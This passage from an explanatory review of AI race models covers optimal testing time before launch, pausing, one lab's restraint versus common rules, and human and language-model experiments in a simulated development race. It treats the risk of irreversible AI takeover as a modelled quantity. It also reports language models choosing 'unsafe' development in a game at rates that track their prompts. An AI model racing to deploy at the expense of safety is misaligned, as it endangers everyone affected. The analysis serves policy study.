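Take f₀ = 0.50, *m* = 0.05, *q* = 0.60 and *k* = 0.10. The developer's AI starts out slightly less dangerous than its rivals', and testing could make it much safer. With *r* = 0.10, the first month of testing cuts the developer's risk by about 4.5 percentage points, while the chance that a rival launches first adds 1 point of expected risk. After five months, the developer's risk has fallen to 0.325. Another month of testing would then remove 2.75 points of risk and add the same amount, so the developer should launch. Testing removes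 less risk than it did at first because the easy improvements come first, and delay adds more because the safety gap between the developer's AI and its rivals' has widened.

| Rival arrival rate *r* | Average wait for a rival | Best testing time | Risk at launch | Chance a rival launches first | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 months | 15.9 months | 14% | 27% | 73% |
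| 0.10 | 10 months | 4.9 months | 33% | 39% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 3.3 months | 0.9 months | 46% | 23% | 51% |
| 0.45 or more | 2.2 months or less | none | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Above *r* = 0.45, even the first month of testing lowers the chance of a good outcome. With no rivals, the developer could test for as long as it liked and bring that chance close to 95 per cent. At *r* = 0.02, a developer that launches at the best time still faces a 27 per cent chance of disaster, about 16 points of which come from rivals and 10 from its own AI. The old objection that making one AI safe leaves much of the danger in place is therefore correct, though testing still raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 73 per cent.

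At *r* = 0.02, the exact launch date matters little. Testing for 12 or 24 months instead of 16 lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than 2 percentage points. The floor, *m*, also has little effect on the best testing time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to build AGI, also includes diminishing returns to safety research but has no floor, so enough research makes success almost certain. Setting *m* to zero in this calculation leaves the best testing time at about 16 months and raises the chance of a good outcome to 76 per cent.

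### What the case for haste assumes

The usual argument for haste is that a careful developer should launch before a reckless one does. In the model, this argument depends on a high *r* and two other conditions.

The first is that rivals are more dangerous than the developer. If *q* is no greater than f₀, the developer initially loses nothing if a rival launches first, so some testing is worthwhile whatever *r* is. With *q* = 0.50 and *r* = 0.10, the best testing time rises from five months to seven. Even if an average of one rival arrived each month, the developer should test for about a month, although this would raise the chance of a good outcome only from 50 to 52 per cent.

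A developer is poorly placed to judge whether its rivals are more dangerous. Each of two developers might estimate its own risk at 50 per cent and the other's at 60 per cent. Both would then see a reason to hurry, but at least one would be wrong about which is more dangerous.

The case for launching early also depends on the launched AI stopping later rivals. Let *p* be the probability that a good AI does this. If it does not, a rival eventually launches, and the rival's AI is disastrous with probability *q*, as before. Suppose also that the developer leaves its own AI switched off if the rival launches first and the rival's AI turns out well.

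Launching first now helps only if the developer's AI is good, it stops the rival, and the rival's AI would have been disastrous. The chance of all this is pq(1 − f). Launching first does harm if the developer's AI is disastrous and the rival's would have been good, which has probability (1 − q)f. The cost of being beaten is the difference between them:

pq(1 − f) − (1 − q)f

When *p* = 1, this is q − f again. When *p* = 0, it is negative, so launching before the rival does not improve safety. It would only add a second chance of disaster to the one the rival creates anyway.

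With the numbers above, the cost at the start is positive only if *p* is more than two thirds. If *p* is lower, the developer should do some testing however fast rivals arrive. At *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.10, it should test for almost nine months instead of five. Testing for that long gives a 46 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 35 per cent if it launches at once.

So the safety argument for launching early depends on something like a protective act. A developer that intends to build a safe AI, sell it and leave its rivals alone has a *p* close to zero. It may have commercial reasons to be first, but it can't use the danger from others to justify cutting its tests short. It could reply that being first would give it influence over laws and standards. In that case, *p* is the chance that this influence stops unsafe launches.

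### Sharing, defences and leaks

A developer can also reduce the danger its rivals pose by sharing its safety findings. If rivals use them, *q* falls. Lowering *q* from 0.60 to 0.45 at *r* = 0.10 raises the chance of a good outcome from 57 to 64 per cent. The best testing time also rises, from five months to eight, because a rival launching first is less dangerous.

Better defences also lower *q*. If they work equally well against the developer's own AI, they lower f₀ and *m* too. Halving all three halves both sides of the stopping rule, so the best testing time stays the same. But at *r* = 0.10, the chance of disaster falls from 43 to 22 per cent.

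Leaks have the opposite effect. If theft of the developer's work raises *r* from 0.02 to 0.10 before testing begins, the best testing time falls from 16 months to five, and the chance of a good outcome falls from 73 to 57 per cent. Publishing safety research can have a similar effect if it also reveals how to build more capable systems. If publication lowered *q* to 0.45 and left *r* at 0.02, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 73 to 78 per cent. But if it also doubled *r* to 0.04, the chance would be 72 per cent, slightly worse than publishing nothing.

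To deal with this problem, *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that American AI companies should eventually have to use at least 25 per cent of their computing power for safety research and publish the results and the code. Auditors could approve exceptions, for instance for code that would reveal a model's architecture. The group wants publication mainly because regulators cannot easily tell safety research from capability research, and a company has little reason to do capability research that it must publish. The group also acknowledges that companies may keep their best code out of experiments that they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant.

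The same proposal gives a reason to think that *r* depends partly on the leader. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from using algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A leader that pauses gives its rivals less to copy. If it also improves its security during the pause, it might reach the most dangerous capabilities with a larger lead than if it had raced.

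### Misjudging the rivals

Developers must act on their estimate of *r*, which may be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.02 but the developer believes it is 0.10 and launches after five months. The chance of a good outcome is then 65 per cent instead of 73. The opposite mistake lowers the chance by about as much. If the true rate is 0.10 and the developer tests for 16 months, the chance is 49 per cent instead of 57, which is slightly worse than launching at once.

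Competition among scientists offers some evidence about which mistake is more likely. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model a similar choice, in which a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the result, with diminishing returns, but gives a competitor more time to publish first. In their model, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them. If AI developers behave similarly, *r* will be highest for the most valuable capabilities, some of which may also be the most dangerous.

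Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they varied how much competition researchers thought they faced. Believing that a project was very competitive was enough to make researchers work faster and plan fewer quality checks, whether or not a rival existed. In a separate survey described by iSchools, 877 structural biologists overestimated both how likely they were to be beaten to publication and how much it would harm them. In the model, these are overestimates of *r* and of the harm from losing, and each shortens testing. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences "are catastrophic when they're probably not."

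An overestimate of *r* does not show that developers' fears about *q* are exaggerated, because a scientist who loses a race can still publish, whereas a developer that loses to an unsafe AI may have no second chance. A survey of biologists also does not establish the value of *r* in AI, and the record of past discoveries is a better guide to it.

### Not knowing how well testing works

The developer may know even less about *k*. With the other numbers unchanged, testing is worthwhile at the start only if *r* is less than 4.5 times *k*. If *r* = 0.10, the developer should launch at once when *k* = 0.02, because the limit is then 0.09, but should test for five months when *k* = 0.10.

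Suppose the developer cannot tell which of these two values is right and tests for five months anyway. It gains 7 percentage points over launching at once if *k* is 0.10 and loses about 1 point if *k* is 0.02. If the two values are equally likely, the tests are worth running, and the developer can do better by watching how quickly its risk falls and stopping early if the tests achieve little. Any value of *k* is a guess without evidence on how much testing a limited system lowers the risk of an unlimited one.

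Slow progress in testing can justify either a long delay or none. At *r* = 0.02, the best testing time is about four months if *k* = 1, 16 months if *k* = 0.10 and 25 months if *k* = 0.02, but zero if *k* = 0.004. The developer soon gets most of the benefit if testing works very quickly, and gains too little to justify waiting if it barely works. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds the same pattern in a model with no rivals, where the harm from waiting is that people die of ordinary causes before a superintelligence can cure them.

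Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. On those figures, launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds 97 per cent. But each month of delay does little harm, because a remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 0.2 per cent a month, a tenth of the lowest rival rate in the table. This helps explain why he favours high-risk launches over never launching but still finds that a delay of months or a few years is often best.

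He also expects *k* to change. Before the real system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop theories. Once it exists, they can study it directly, so he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it. This plan is riskier when rivals can steal or copy the finished system, because the pause comes when *r* may be at its highest.

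In another version of Bostrom's model, the developer does not know how dangerous its system is. The initial risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely, and the developer runs a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. Bostrom notes that such tests cannot reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and are useful only if decision-makers will act on the results.

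### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In the model, one lab divides its growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator wants to guarantee that the danger in any month stays below a ceiling and that the lab reaches each level of capability by a deadline. Rivals appear only as the reason for the deadline.

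The inputs are judgements, and most come from a worked example by AI Futures Project. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way is 75 per cent, though regulation could cut that risk to about 40 per cent. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, the group's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up.

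From them he works out how productive safety research must be:

- Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the danger almost six times.
- If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in all.
- The lab has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.
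- If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, which is 17.2 divided by 30, no policy can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, since a lab that devoted all its resources to safety would never build the final system. Gan therefore looks for a plan that allows for both safety research and building the system. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then repeats its original development programme a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the programme needs one eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The lab can keep both promises with this plan if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the central scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of the lab's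 services over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, the initial research can be shortened to 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 per cent.

The 8 per cent is not comparable with the 27 per cent chance of disaster in the illustration above, because it leaves out anything a rival might do and is based on the assumption that the danger ends when the lab completes the final system, perhaps because that system helps to align its successors.

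Under Gan's rule for waiting, an extra month of safety research is worthwhile if it removes more future danger than the current model poses by running for that month. At the start, it removes about 50 times as much. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little danger lies ahead, that waiting is no longer worthwhile. The illustration assumes that the bounded AI is harmless during testing, so it leaves out this kind of danger. If testing carried a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster each month, the best testing time at *r* = 0.02 would fall from 16 months to about 13.

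The rule is relevant to Bostrom's advice to save the pause for later. In Gan's central scenario, a 12-month pause does the most good at the very start, because what researchers learn early makes every later model safer. Even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, starting at once is still best. Waiting clearly helps only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes obsolete. The best pause then starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. So the case for pausing late depends on how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones.

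The two models differ most in their assumptions about rivals. In the illustration a rival might launch at any moment, while Gan's lab can safely use its whole 12 months. Suppose rivals in the illustration take 12 months on average to launch, so that *r* is one twelfth. The developer should then test for about six months and has a 58 per cent chance of a good outcome. If it knew that no rival could launch before month 12, it could test until just before then and have an 81 per cent chance. Reliable information about rivals would therefore raise the chance of a good outcome by 23 percentage points without slowing the rivals down.

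Both models also assume that rivals don't react to what the developer does. Real rivals do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

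## Models and experiments on what one developer's restraint achieves

When one developer slows down, its rivals may carry on as before, speed up to take the lead, or slow down too. The calculation of when to stop testing assumed they would carry on as before. If they speed up, a developer that pauses to experiment on a limited AI loses its head start faster than it expected. If they slow down, the developer gains time, and the danger from their AIs also falls.

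Researchers usually use game theory to work out which of these to expect. They specify what each player wants, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Models of AI races reach different conclusions, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

### The first race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with "Racing to the precipice", published in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much effort to spend on safety. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster, but precautions slow a team down, so each team is tempted to take slightly fewer than its rivals.

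The three found that adding teams can raise the danger, and so can teams knowing more about their rivals' progress. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe this second effect as an information hazard. Teams that know they are nearly level can see that a small cut in safety would win the race, whereas a team that has to guess its rivals' progress cannot tell how much it would gain from a cut.

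The teams choose only once, so none of them can respond to another's restraint. The model helps explain why a team would cut corners, but studying whether a rival would reciprocate restraint requires a model in which the teams can change their choices.

### When a rival might slow down too

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's does. Firms "race" when they go at full speed and "pace" when they stay level with the threshold.

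The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- Low risk. Both firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing together.
- Intermediate risk. Both racing and both pacing are equilibria, and the firms would prefer to pace.
- High risk. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but a race in which nobody ever slows down no longer is.

Suppose safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The boundaries between the three ranges of risk are then (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The first is the profit growth each firm gives up if both pace. If the risk is below this, even a perfectly reliable agreement to pace would not be worth it to the firms. The second is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing alone. If the risk is above this, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never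 does. Between the two boundaries, a firm gains from restraint only if its rival also paces.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range, in which a firm level with safety has a small lead. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.345 on their scale. If it slows down until its rival catches up, they are worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. The possible gain is almost five times the possible loss, so the leader should slow down if it sees more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will start pacing. Slowing down risks little here because the lead is small and the firm can go back to racing, but a firm further ahead would have more to lose.

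Restraint also has to begin before the leader is far above the safety threshold. Past that point, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, which is one way that experiments on a limited AI could help if their results reached everyone. But in a version of the model where risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

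Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that pauses alone. Suppose two firms are level with safety and one of them stops. The other now decides how much risk they both run, and a disaster would end its own profits too. It could keep level with safety, run no risk, and later do at least as well as it would by racing from that point. It will therefore choose a more dangerous path only if that is more profitable, and a path that probably ends in disaster is not. The rival's self-interest thus also protects the firm that paused. Fudenberg and Koh work backwards from later moments to earlier ones to derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster, provided that safety advances at more than half of full speed and the firms discount future profits heavily enough. The protection depends on the rival understanding the danger, because a rival that wrongly believes its AI is safe has no reason to hold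 back.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version, each firm sees its rival's models only when they go on the market, some time after they are built. During that delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. Pacing never survives when the risk is low, may survive at intermediate risk only if the delay is short enough, and can survive any delay when the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

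The earlier finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous comes from "Racing to the precipice", where teams make one decision and can use the knowledge only to judge how much safety to cut. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can also use it to catch a rival that abandons restraint, and the prospect of getting caught gives both firms a reason to keep to it. So openness about progress probably helps most when developers have already begun to restrain themselves, and may do harm when they have not.

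### One lab out of three

Gan estimates how much one lab's restraint would reduce the risk. His model has three labs in one country going through the same stretch of development as the single lab in his work on deadlines. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half of everything at stake, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning it. A lab with a year's lead over two rivals that are level with each other would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

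Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove to be worthwhile. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint value, the month must remove 0.25 per cent on his scale of accumulated hazard. For a lab in a race, the threshold is 8.3 per cent, about 33 times as high. Of that, 0.25 is the ordinary cost of waiting for profits, 0.5 is there because the lab ignores how its speed affects the other two labs, and 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

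Racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts research to 0.06 per cent, stretches the 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk to 6 per cent. Gan then lets one lab slow down by itself while the other two choose whatever suits them:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only that lab slows | Risk if all three adopt its share |
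|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A lab that almost stops therefore achieves 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. Its rivals also slow down, but this accounts for only 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the risk falls, since the risk would be about 61 per cent by Gan's formula if they had stayed at 50 per cent. The other 14 points come from the restrained lab adding much less danger itself. The two rivals were originally responsible for two thirds of the danger, and most of that remains.

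Rivals slow down in this case because, with one competitor nearly out of the contest, each of them is more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. Their reaction depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of a company's value. With three labs, rivals are exactly at the point where they do not react to small acts of restraint. If the prize were relatively smaller, they would speed up.

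The common rule achieves much less if there is a limit on how long it can delay the labs. The 6 per cent figure requires all three labs to take almost six years over something they could do in 18 months, and the model includes no foreign rivals who could take advantage of the delay. If the rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best it could achieve is 47 per cent. That is still 10 points better than one lab nearly stopping, compared with 51 points better without the limit.

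The number of labs also matters, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found. Two racing labs run a 53 per cent risk, and four or five run an 81 per cent risk, with nearly all their computing power going into capability research. These figures assume that splitting the industry among more labs does not in itself add danger. If each extra lab does add danger, every lab may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

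### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from the same AI Futures Project judgements that he used in his work on deadlines. He chose the size of the prize himself, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, so the speed of the race is an assumption of the model rather than a result. The labs also fix their research shares for the whole period, so none can promise to slow down if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can make that promise, which is largely why restraint can spread in their model.

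Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. By his formula, if one lab adopted the rule's research share and its rivals did not react, the risk would fall to about 19 per cent, achieving a little under a third of that reduction. The fraction is similar to before because it depends mostly on the lab being one of three.

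The lower risk also changes why the labs race. At a full-speed risk of 75 per cent, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. At 25 per cent, it accounts for 44 per cent, and the labs' disregard for the danger they impose on each other matters more. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 per cent, the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. If labs share that view, they have little reason of their own to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk range.

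### Sharing what the labs learn

In this model, labs respond to better safety methods by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit. Suppose safety research becomes a quarter more productive at every lab, perhaps because someone shared what they learned from a limited AI. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, the extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Sharing is still worthwhile because most of the benefit survives, but a developer that publishes its safety findings should expect its rivals to use some of the extra safety to go faster.

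In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability research at once, the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. None could get ahead, so none would have reason to hurry for the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab that sped up would have to consider the whole increase in danger, not just its own part.

Gan presents this remedy as an ideal that real releases do not reach. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start during the delay, and one that holds back its best work has a private reason to race again. Foreign rivals can also read what the labs publish, so the remedy suits a race in which every serious competitor takes part. A voluntary accord on safety controls, such as the one six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, does not slow the race in Gan's model because it leaves each lab free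 to choose its speed.

### When a worse disaster does not slow anyone down

In the models so far, players become more cautious as disaster becomes more likely. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the disaster may make no difference. He considers two countries close to deploying AGI, each deciding whether to go first.

Suppose two countries can each deploy an AGI that has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying it lowers a country's payoff by 1. A safe AGI adds 3 to the payoff of the country that deploys first and nothing to the other's, while a disaster subtracts 20 from both. The country that goes first can expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −2.6. The one that comes second can expect −4, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the benefit. Each country expects to lose by going first, but both hurry because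 coming second is worse. If a disaster subtracts 40 instead, the figures become −6.6 and −8. Going first is still better by 1.4, because the extra harm falls on both countries whichever of them deploys.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a country prefers going first to coming second whenever the AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 6.25. Doubling the harm from a disaster raises the second threshold to 11.25 but doesn't change the first, so a bigger potential disaster widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan also expects "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten civilisation, to leave the race unchanged, since the winner would still take everything.

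The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one country waits, its rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so waiting prevents nothing. If the rival might wait as well, waiting does lower the chance of disaster, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already near the finish and assume the other will go ahead. Tan has shown that a large shared danger is not enough to stop a race that everyone already believes is unstoppable, but he has not shown that this belief is correct.

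Things get worse if each country thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Each then has an extra reason to go first, equal to the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference in safety it perceives. In the example, a country that gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent would gain 2 units from this alone. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the country would go first even if a safe AGI were worth nothing to it. A larger disaster does affect the decision here, because it makes the country that fears disaster most the keenest to deploy.

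Tan proposes two remedies. One is liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe AGI, which would not cancel out because the other side would not pay it. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability for lesser disasters would still discourage reckless deployment in general, because a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be that severe. The other remedy is to give the loser a share of the value of a safe AGI. In the example, the suicide region disappears once that share reaches about 44 per cent, since coming second is then no longer much worse than coming first.

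### A leader that pauses while its rival races

Roussel and colleagues also model two states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses puts safety first and runs no such risk, though it may still win if it is far enough ahead. The results depend mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory.

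There are four possible outcomes. In the first, both states race. In the second, both pause whatever the other does. In the third, called Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only chance to win.

In their formulas, evenly matched states race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, assuming the winner takes everything and the outcome depends closely on who is ahead. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust case. A state would pause even if its rival raced only above 8.9 times. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the 8.9 threshold to about 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

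A state can reduce risk more by pausing alone if it has a lead. Between equals, a lone pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the state that keeps racing will probably win. A leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced still wins about 62 per cent of the time if it alone pauses, and the risk falls to under 6 per cent. That reduction is more than 60 per cent of what a mutual pause would achieve, over twice the fraction in Gan's model.

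This result follows from the assumption that the race ends as soon as somebody wins, so a leader that builds a safe superintelligence also prevents its rival from building an unsafe one. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. If so, the leader's pause would protect people much less.

They also argue that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because governments and the public take the danger more seriously, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they do not show whether any government's estimate of the harm has passed the model's thresholds.

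### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to see how they play in practice. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race and in each round chose between safe development, which moved the company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more in that round. A game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

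A winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the fraction of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. People chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

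One reason may be that playing unsafe occasionally could raise a person's expected earnings a lot at little risk. In a nine-round game against someone who always played safe, a person who chose unsafe once would win outright. Even with the maximum risk of a setback set at 90 per cent, that person would face only a 10 per cent risk and could expect about 99 units of the game's currency, compared with 59 if both always played safe. But if both always played unsafe, each could expect only about 7.

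The title's claim about falling behind comes from an unplanned analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was narrowly statistically significant when controlling for each person's first move (p = 0.048), but not without that control (p = 0.113). It disappeared after a person's own unsafe choice. In a simpler analysis of all these situations together, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

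The rival's last move was a better predictor of a person's next choice. Among people who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just played unsafe than if the rival had played safe (p = 0.002). This suggests that people tend to answer restraint with restraint, which matters for the intermediate range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader should slow down if it has a reasonable hope that its rival will follow. The result does not establish cause and effect, because both players' moves also depend on what had already happened between them.

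Experimenters know the exact incentives in a laboratory game, as they can't with real AI companies, so they can measure how people respond to them. But the results don't establish how large those incentives are outside the laboratory, or how a board of directors would behave with billions of pounds at stake. This game also left out the most important feature of the models, because a setback hurt only the winner. Players had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness, or to hope that the rival's self-interest would keep them both safe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later versions. An experiment that randomly paired some players with a rival who slows down would directly test the effect of one player's restraint.

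### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against itself. They compared 60 player records from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano's share, 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent.

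The averages were similar, but the behaviour differed. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People's records appeared in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. The choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5 depended mainly on the rival's last move, but that move did little to predict GPT-5-nano's choices.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time in races with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. It played unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent), which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). The researchers suspect that this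 reversal is mostly mechanical, since a player that often plays unsafe advances faster and so tends to be in the lead.

Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious of six versions to the most daring raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' choices therefore reflect their instructions more than any settled attitude to safety. Among people, measured appetite for risk was almost uncorrelated with how they played (−0.015).

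Some of the models may also not have been able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Its play also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the change depended on which letter stood for which word. They did not run the same full test on the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how much of those models' play came from strategy rather than confusion about the score.

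## The record on how soon others make the same discovery

In a laboratory game, the experimenter decides how quickly a rival can advance. For real rivals, the main evidence comes from the history of discovery and from recent measurements of how far AI developers trail one another.

### Discoveries made more than once

Observers have long noticed that two people often make the same discovery at around the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted rival telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they compiled the list by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901. They concluded that once an invention's preconditions are in place, it becomes inevitable,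 no matter who makes it.

Their list shows that duplicate discoveries happen, but not how often, because they did not count the discoveries that only one person made. Critics also complained that the list's standard for treating two inventions as the same was vague.

The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single author (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that others later rediscovered. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also identified the main weakness in this evidence, which is that historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many competent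 people have to work on a problem, or for how long, before a solution becomes likely. Merton warned that if funders supported only one team per problem to avoid duplication, some discoveries might no longer be inevitable.

Researchers have recently replaced hand-made lists with searches of large databases. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, because he assumed those authors were crediting both papers with the same discovery. He describes the method in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. The method found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of medical research, but it misses papers that few people cite and teams that gave up when somebody else published first.

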